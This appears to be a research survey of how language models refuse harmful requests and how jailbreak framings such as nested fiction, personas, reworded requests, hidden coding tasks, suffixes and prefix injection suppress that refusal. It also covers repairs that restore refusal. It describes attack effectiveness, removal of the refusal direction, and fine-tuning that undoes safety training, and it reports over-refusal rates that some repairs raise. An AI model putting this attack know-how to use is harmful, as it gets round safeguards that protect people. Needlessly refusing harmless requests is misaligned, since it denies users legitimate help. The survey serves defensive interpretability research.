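Attention heads in earlier layers affect refusal partly through later feed-forward blocks. When Weng and colleagues altered these heads, the model's tendency to refuse shifted. Resetting the later feed-forward blocks to their original outputs removed much of the shift, considerably more than resetting later attention did. A head may therefore appear to suppress refusal when it only passes less information to the blocks that write the refusal signal. A search confined to heads would wrongly classify this weaker input as suppression.

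Weng and colleagues also examined six Qwen reasoning models. The feed-forward blocks added little to the refusal signal at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning. At the start of the answer, the harm-specific change in R, summed over all layers, jumped to a median of 16.8. Yin and colleagues, however, found high refusal scores during the reasoning. Most of this difference comes from how the two groups measured refusal. R depends on the next word, which is seldom the start of a refusal in the middle of a chain of thought. Yin and colleagues' classifier can respond to harm in the model's internal state whatever the next word is. In both results, the decisive step comes just before the answer.

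### Answers that compete with refusal, and refusal that blocks answers

Multiple-choice questions make the competition between answering and refusing easier to study, because the answer is a single letter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) used 3,668 questions that test hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B refused some of these when they were posed as open-ended questions, but almost never when the models had to choose an option.

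The main cause was the instruction to reply with only a letter, rather than the options themselves. On questions that Llama refused in most open-ended runs, the probability of its usual refusal opening was still about 0.5 when the prompt listed the options. With a sentence announcing a multiple-choice question, the probability was between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter lowered it to about 0.05. The effect was the same for three wordings of the instruction, and whether it appeared in the system prompt or the user's message.

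The framing also changed the model's internal state. In Llama, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.12 for the most frequently refused questions when they were open-ended. It fell below 0.04 when the same questions were multiple-choice, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. In Qwen, the difference was weak and based on few refused questions.

To test whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal, the researchers ablated the ten heads in Llama that most directly promoted the four letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal opening rose from less than 0.01 to 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. In Qwen, refusal did not return.

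Epifantsev and colleagues regard the Llama result as direct evidence that the heads compete with refusal, but the probability of refusal rises only to 0.05, a tenth of what it is without the letter instruction. The rise could also happen without any suppression inside the model. The probabilities of all possible first tokens sum to 1, so if the letters become less likely, other tokens become more likely, including those that open a refusal. Ablating random heads doesn't control for this, because it left the letters' probabilities unchanged.

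Anthropic researchers reported the opposite interference in Claude 3.5 Haiku in November 2025: a statement of harmful intent before a multiple-choice question made the model choose wrong answers. On 129 two-option questions they wrote, Claude answered all correctly without the statement and 48.1 per cent correctly with it, about the same as guessing. The wrong answers are neither refusals nor harmful compliance, because they follow the required format without giving the correct information.

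Claude still represented the correct answer. In about 93 per cent of cases, a feature for correct answers was more active on the right option than on the wrong one. The error arose in the attention heads that normally attend to the correct option and copy its letter forward. A "refuse and redirect" feature, which is active when Claude detects harm and offers an alternative, interacted with features for harm in the options and lowered these heads' attention scores.

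This can reverse the choice. Suppose the correct option starts with a score of 4 and the wrong one with 2. If the harm features are more active on the correct option because it contains the dangerous information, the interaction might subtract 3 from its score and only 0.5 from the other's. The scores become 1 and 1.5, and the head copies the wrong letter.

Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent, even when the researchers changed only how certain middle-layer heads used it. Strengthening the harm feature on the wrong option, so that both options looked dangerous, raised accuracy to 81 per cent. But weakening the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably improve accuracy, which suggests that other features carry the same information. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

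The two studies are compatible if answering and refusing inhibit each other. The strict letter instruction favours answering in Llama, while the stated intent to cause harm favours refusal in Claude. The Anthropic researchers traced an inhibitory route that blocks an answer, from one feature through specific heads, and reversed most of its effect. The evidence that a framing can block a refusal is weaker, because the ablation in Llama had a small effect in one of two models.

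### Weaker refusal or a stronger answer

In *JailbreakScope* (USENIX Security 2026), He, Wang and colleagues measured both sides of this competition for more kinds of attack, testing seven on five models from the Llama and Vicuna families. In each model, they picked the head that most directly promotes a refusal on harmful prompts and the one that most directly promotes an affirmative opening on harmless prompts. They concluded that all the attacks weaken the refusal head and strengthen the affirming head.

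Their measurements consistently support the second half of this claim but include exceptions to the first. The table gives the refusal head's output for three of the attacks, scaled so that its average on plain harmful requests is 1.

| Attack | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Automated rewording | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
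| Nested fiction | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

In 8 of the 35 attack-model pairs, the refusal head kept more than 98 per cent of its usual output. The averages may understate the weakening in successful attacks if they include prompts that the models still refused. The affirming head became more active in all 35 pairs, though only slightly in a few. Under nested fiction, it reached 87 to 100 per cent of its level on harmless prompts in every model, while the refusal head's output fell by between about a quarter and nine tenths.

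A stronger affirmative signal can end a refusal without any change in the refusal signal. Suppose that a model chooses between the two openings with scores r for refusing and c for complying. The probability of refusing is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(c − r))

With r = 5 and c = 2, the model refuses with a probability of 0.95. If a framing raises c to 8, the probability falls to 0.05, even though r, the drive to refuse, is still 5. A measure based on the difference between refusal and compliance words, such as the one Weng and colleagues used, cannot distinguish a rise in c from a weaker refusal signal.

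A framing, such as a story or a half-filled form, may work mainly because the model continues the text it is given. The story makes its next part probable, and the form makes its next entry probable, whether or not the model has learned to refuse. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports a similar effect in a model without safety training, which supports this explanation for one attack.

Researchers don't yet know whether the same holds for fiction or an imposed format. They could test this by running the framed prompts on each model's base version and checking whether the affirming heads respond as strongly there. The Anthropic researchers made this comparison for their multiple-choice questions, and the base model answered every one correctly despite the stated harmful intent. The interference in Claude therefore depends on its later training, unlike the effect of supplied opening words.

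In Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, the refusal head loses nine tenths of its output under nested fiction. Competition from a stronger answer can't explain this loss either. Something in those models reduces the refusal signal itself, through either suppression or weaker input to the head.

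## What attempts to restore refusal show

Each method for restoring refusal assumes a cause for its loss, so how well the method works is evidence about that cause. If framings work by weakening the refusal direction, returning it to its usual strength should restore refusal, and a model trained to refuse without it should resist most framings. If the model still detects harm but this no longer triggers refusal, linking detection to refusal should help, unless the framing also prevents detection. If a framing suppresses many safety features, restoring one should have little effect and restoring many should have more. If a framing mainly strengthens the model's tendency to answer, weakening that tendency should help.

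### How a repair can work for the wrong reason

A strong enough push towards refusal can override any of these mechanisms. In the earlier example of two competing scores, a framing made refusal unlikely just by adding 6 to the score for complying. Adding 6 to the refusal score as well restores the original probability, even though the framing never weakened the refusal signal.

A successful repair is stronger evidence about the cause if it returns a signal only to its normal level and the model still answers harmless requests in the same framing. The edits that Chowdhury and colleagues made under role-play failed the second condition in Gemma, which then refused nearly everything. The evidence is also stronger if the theory correctly predicts which framings will resist the repair.

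### Resetting the refusal direction and training without it

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, tested the single-direction explanation on Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They used four kinds of attack: optimised suffixes, automated rewording with PAIR, prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm, and templates that people had written. For each successful attack, they ran the prompt again and replaced the state h at every layer with

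h′ = h − (h · r̂)r̂ + m r̂

where m is the average projection on the refusal direction for the same requests without the attack. This returns the signal to its usual level and no further, yet it stopped most of the attacks from working. If they had worked only by making the answer more attractive, the reset would have changed little. The fall along this direction therefore matters, but the experiment doesn't show whether lost attention, weaker drive or suppression caused it. The reset would probably also make the models refuse harmless requests in the same templates, because adding the direction has that effect on plain ones.

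Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests while removing the direction during part of the training, so the models had to learn to refuse using other information. The training data contained 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones, but none of the attacks. The table compares this method with ordinary refusal training on the same data. It gives the percentage of replies that were harmful, averaged over three automated judges.

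| Model | Training | Suffix | Automated rewording | Human templates | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | none added | 27.1 | 29.9 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
| | ordinary | 28.3 | 29.1 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
| | without the direction | 13.3 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | none added | 63.5 | 69.7 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| | ordinary | 57.5 | 43.4 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| | without the direction | 16.6 | 21.8 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
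| Gemma 7B | none added | 61.4 | 38.4 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| | ordinary | 54.7 | 29.5 | 9.9 | 44.2 |
| | without the direction | 11.6 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

The last column shows that models can learn to refuse without the direction, so they depend on it because of how developers usually train them. The new method did much better than ordinary training against suffixes and automated rewording. But against the human templates, which are closest to the framings that users write, ordinary training achieved most of the improvement in Mistral and all of it in Gemma.

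Another version of Gemma makes the results harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues trained it to resist disturbances to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, without targeting the refusal direction. It gave harmful replies to 14.9 per cent of the suffix attacks and 14.8 per cent of the reworded requests, not far above the figures in the table. But when they removed the refusal direction, 64.4 per cent of its replies were harmful. A model can therefore resist these attacks while its refusals still depend heavily on one direction. The training may have made that direction harder for a prompt to weaken, which would also fit the single-direction explanation.

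Training without the direction did little harm to the models' other behaviour. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than one point, and scores for open-ended conversation fell by at most 0.26 on a ten-point scale. Mistral answered 88.4 per cent of the harmless XSTest questions, compared with 92.4 per cent otherwise, while the other two models' rates changed by half a point or less. However, the training data included 150 XSTest questions, so the models may refuse harmless requests more often on other material.

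Some suffixes still worked on the retrained Llama, often by making it reply in another language or in very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues suspect that the requests they used to compute the direction were too uniform. If so, refusal in other kinds of language depends partly on something this direction doesn't capture.

### Three attacks, three patterns

In the second explanation, harm recognition and refusal are separate signals. Researchers at Tsinghua University, Southeast University and Microsoft measured both in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for *HARC*, published in July 2026. Like Zhao and colleagues, they took the harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and the refusal direction from the template tokens after it. The table shows their results for a late layer of Llama when an attack succeeded.

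| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona without rules | present | lowered |
| Automated rewording (PAIR) | below its level on harmless requests | raised |
| Request hidden in a coding task | close to harmless | close to harmless |

Only the persona case fits the idea that detecting harm doesn't always trigger refusal. In the coding task, the model seems not to detect the harm at all. The reworded requests are the strangest case, because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. This contradicts the researchers' summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt.

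The *HARC* result also seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that PAIR moved the models' states away from refusal and that resetting the refusal direction stopped the attack. One possible reason is that Yu and colleagues measured their direction at the last token of the user's turn. Depending on where that token falls, their direction may have contained more of what *HARC* calls harmfulness, which PAIR did lower. Another possible reason is that rewording increased the models' tendency to answer enough to outweigh an active refusal signal.

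The patterns were less distinct in Qwen. In the late layer the researchers plotted, persona and reworded prompts both produced moderate to high values on both signals. Elsewhere, they report that rewording pushed the harm signal below zero in both models, most strongly in early and late layers.

The researchers also measured the harm and refusal signals during the first 32 tokens of the reply. With the persona and the rewording, both signals became strong again while the model was writing the harmful answer. With the coding task, they rose only moderately. The researchers conclude that the model detects the harm in its reply too late to change course. They probably overstate the recovery, because they measured each type of prompt at the token where its signal peaks.

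### Training harm and refusal to rise together

The *HARC* training method tries to make both signals active on every harmful request. It fine-tunes a small set of added weights to reduce

L = max(0, 0.5 − p₁) + max(0, 0.5 − p₂)

where p₁ is the cosine similarity between the model's state and the harmfulness direction, and p₂ is the same for refusal. Suppose a request gives p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.1. The first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training pushes the refusal signal up. On harmless requests, training penalises any positive value of either signal. A similar pair of terms covers the reply. Two further terms teach the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

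Nothing in the formula makes one signal depend on the other, although the researchers call this coupling. Training could therefore raise refusal directly on anything that resembles the harmful examples. After training, the two directions did become more similar in the trained layers, and the persona and reworded prompts produced states closer to those for plain harmful requests.

The next table shows the effect of each training term separately. An automated judge rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. They call these scores attack success rates, but the scores measure average harmfulness, not the share of harmful replies. The last column is the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model refused.

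| Model | Training | Rewording | Persuasion | Coding task | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | none added | 0.470 | 0.655 | 0.350 | 10.9% |
| | refusal text only | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.455 | 23.9% |
| | plus harmless answers kept stable | 0.180 | 0.130 | 0.390 | 6.5% |
| | plus coupling | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none added | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.417 | 9.1% |
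| | refusal text only | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.505 | 33.9% |
| | plus harmless answers kept stable | 0.350 | 0.360 | 0.490 | 9.6% |
| | plus coupling | 0.140 | 0.040 | 0.340 | 2.6% |

Training on refusal text alone accounts for about 84 per cent of the improvement in Llama and 70 per cent in Qwen, averaged over the three attacks. It requires no assumption about how harm and refusal are connected, but it makes both models refuse far more harmless questions. The fairest test of coupling is to compare the last two rows for each model. Coupling lowered the average score from 0.233 to 0.120 in Llama and from 0.400 to 0.173 in Qwen, and it also reduced over-refusal. On nested fiction, which the table omits, the full method lowered the score from 0.245 to 0.010 in Llama and from 0.637 to 0.010 in Qwen. The researchers checked that the training data contained none of these attack prompts.

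The coding task remained the hardest attack, which the theory predicts because the task leaves neither signal for training to strengthen. But training on refusal text alone made the results for this attack worse, so the attack may simply resist any training on ordinary requests. The theory also implies that coupling during the reply should matter most for this attack, since some recognition of harm appears only then. In Llama, coupling only during the reply scored 0.22, better than the 0.27 for coupling only at the prompt. In Qwen, coupling only at the prompt was better, with 0.27 against 0.33.

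General ability hardly changed in either model. The method also worked on two larger models, though both refused harmless requests more often. In Llama-3.1 70B, the score for reworded requests fell from 0.785 to 0.008 and the score for the coding task from 0.688 to 0.242. On a second test of harmless requests, the refusal rate rose from 2.0 to 7.4 per cent for Llama-3.1 70B and from 2.7 to 14.8 per cent for Qwen2.5 72B.

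The repair is also easy to undo for someone with access to the model's weights. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama on about 160 harmful examples could reverse it, roughly as many as it takes to reverse ordinary refusal training. The researchers did not test prompts designed specifically to defeat the coupled signals.

### Reversing a framing's effect on many features

Swain and Dutta found that restoring single features seldom brought refusals back, and concluded that refusal depends on several features at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) restored many features together in four chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They ran each harmful request with and without a framing and compared the features only at the request's own tokens, so a longer prompt couldn't change the averages just by adding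 tokens, as it could in Swain and Dutta's measurements.

For each feature i, they calculated Δᵢ, its average activation on the plain request minus its average on the same words inside the framing. They selected features that changed consistently and added the changes back while the model ran:

h′ = h + α Σ Δᵢdᵢ

where α sets the strength and dᵢ is the feature's decoder vector. They chose the features using five framings, all of which leave the request's wording intact. They then tested the repair on framings it had not seen, including an imposed data format and several kinds of persuasive rewriting. On these, it gave a better balance of safety and usefulness in all four models than adding a difference in means to the residual stream.

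Effective repairs often needed tens to hundreds of features, as expected if a framing changes many of them. But Assogba and colleagues point out that once they fix the features and the strength, the sum in the formula is the same vector for every prompt. Restoring hundreds of features this way therefore also steers along one direction. So the result can't show which of the two descriptions of refusal is right, just as removing the sum of three features couldn't in the earlier example.

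The selection also leaves out some possible causes. To exclude general effects of the framing text, the researchers dropped every feature that changed in more than 95 per cent of the pairs, which would include any safety feature that nearly every framing weakens. As in the role-play study, measurements at the request also can't detect the effect of instructions that follow it.

Instruction-following suffered most, declining roughly in line with the gain in safety, while knowledge scores barely changed. This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' idea that framings bring instruction-following into conflict with safety. It could also be a side effect of the method, since the framings consist largely of instructions and the selected features may represent those instructions.

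### Weakening the answer and strengthening refusal

In *REINS* (August 2026), Ding, Xu and colleagues intervened on both of the model's competing tendencies, to answer and to refuse. Their test set has 900 harmful requests framed as fiction, professional work and similar tasks. For each prompt, they let the model begin its harmful reply, traced which sparse-autoencoder features supported that opening, and switched off the most influential ones. They then regenerated the reply while strengthening a few features that are active when the model writes refusals. The table shows the results before and after the intervention on 300 requests held out for testing.

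| Model | Harmful replies | Refusals | Unusable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, base | 90.3% → 26.3% | 3.7% → 63.7% | 0.3% → 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, base | 88.7% → 24.8% | 1.7% → 43.9% | 0.0% → 12.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B, chat | 82.0% → 51.7% | 3.0% → 21.3% | 0.3% → 8.0% |

Switching off the features behind the answer reduced harmful replies but mostly produced harmless text that wasn't a refusal. Strengthening the refusal features produced more refusals but left many harmful replies. Only the combination did well on both measures, so weakening the answer and triggering a refusal seem to be partly separate tasks.

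The experiment is weaker evidence of what the framings had done. Ding and colleagues chose the features because they supported the harmful reply, not because a framing had made them more active, and switching off the features that support a text should make that text less likely. The method worked even better on three standard collections of harmful requests, where it cut harmful replies from about half to less than 7 per cent. Most of those requests were plainly worded, so there was little or no framing to undo. The two Qwen models are also base models, so the method may have created refusals rather than restored them. The effect was much smaller in the chat model.

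When the intervention was applied to every prompt, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusals of harmless requests on similar subjects rose from 3.67 to 22.33 per cent, and its score for open-ended conversation fell from 7.25 to 3.15 out of 10. Ding and colleagues avoided most of this by adding a detector that uses the model's features to apply the intervention only to prompts that appear harmful. With the detector, the model refused 4.67 per cent of the harmless requests and scored 7.22 for conversation, while harmful replies stayed at 26.7 per cent.

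The detector identified 99.3 per cent of the framed harmful requests, so the model's internal state differed between these and harmless requests, even though the model usually answered the harmful ones. This doesn't prove that the internal state represented harm, because the detector could also have learned differences in length and form. In the published examples, the harmful prompts are long sets of instructions, while their harmless counterparts are mostly short questions.

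### Refusal without attention heads

The repairs so far all concern transformers, the kind of model that uses attention heads. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, published in September, also studied Falcon-Mamba 7B, which has no attention heads. It carries information forward in a running memory, which in simplified form follows

mₜ = a mₜ₋₁ + b xₜ

where xₜ is the input at token t, and a and b, which vary with the input, set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new token to write.

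This model has no attention heads, but it can refuse harmful requests, and framings can stop it from refusing. Neither refusal nor its failure therefore requires attention heads. Prompts that use prefix injection, a technique for making the reply open agreeably, succeeded 98 per cent of the time. Information about the request could still fade before the reply begins. If the model kept 90 per cent of its memory at each token, only about 1.5 per cent of the earlier memory would remain after 40 tokens of story.

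Bosco and Srinivasan also found that a refusal direction from Llama-3.1 8B works in Falcon-Mamba once it is mapped into that model's internal space. Removing the mapped direction made Falcon-Mamba answer requests it would otherwise refuse, while removing a random direction had much less effect. The result was weaker in RWKV-6, which, like Falcon-Mamba, does not use attention. Similar training data may lead models with quite different designs to represent refusal in similar ways.

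In these experiments, steering refusal effectively required computing the direction from what a block adds to the residual stream. Directions computed from the residual stream itself made the replies degenerate, even in transformers. However, Arditi and colleagues had controlled refusal in 13 transformers with directions from the residual stream, so this failure may depend on the choice of layer and strength.

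Bosco and Srinivasan trained a detector on harmful and harmless prompts, both with and without jailbreak templates. When it marks a prompt as harmful, their defence adds the refusal direction throughout the reply. This lowered the success rate of prefix injection on Falcon-Mamba from 98 to 5 per cent. The detector also marked all 100 prompts that an attacker had optimised against the defence. Of these, 1 per cent succeeded, compared with 15 per cent without the defence.

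Bosco and Srinivasan then compared this with a much simpler rule that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector flags a prompt, and the rule worked just as well. The fixed refusal replaces the model's answer without repairing anything inside the model, so the defence's success can't show what the framing had changed. The detector's accuracy shows only that the model's internal state contains information about harm, since a detector trained for the purpose can use information that the model doesn't use.
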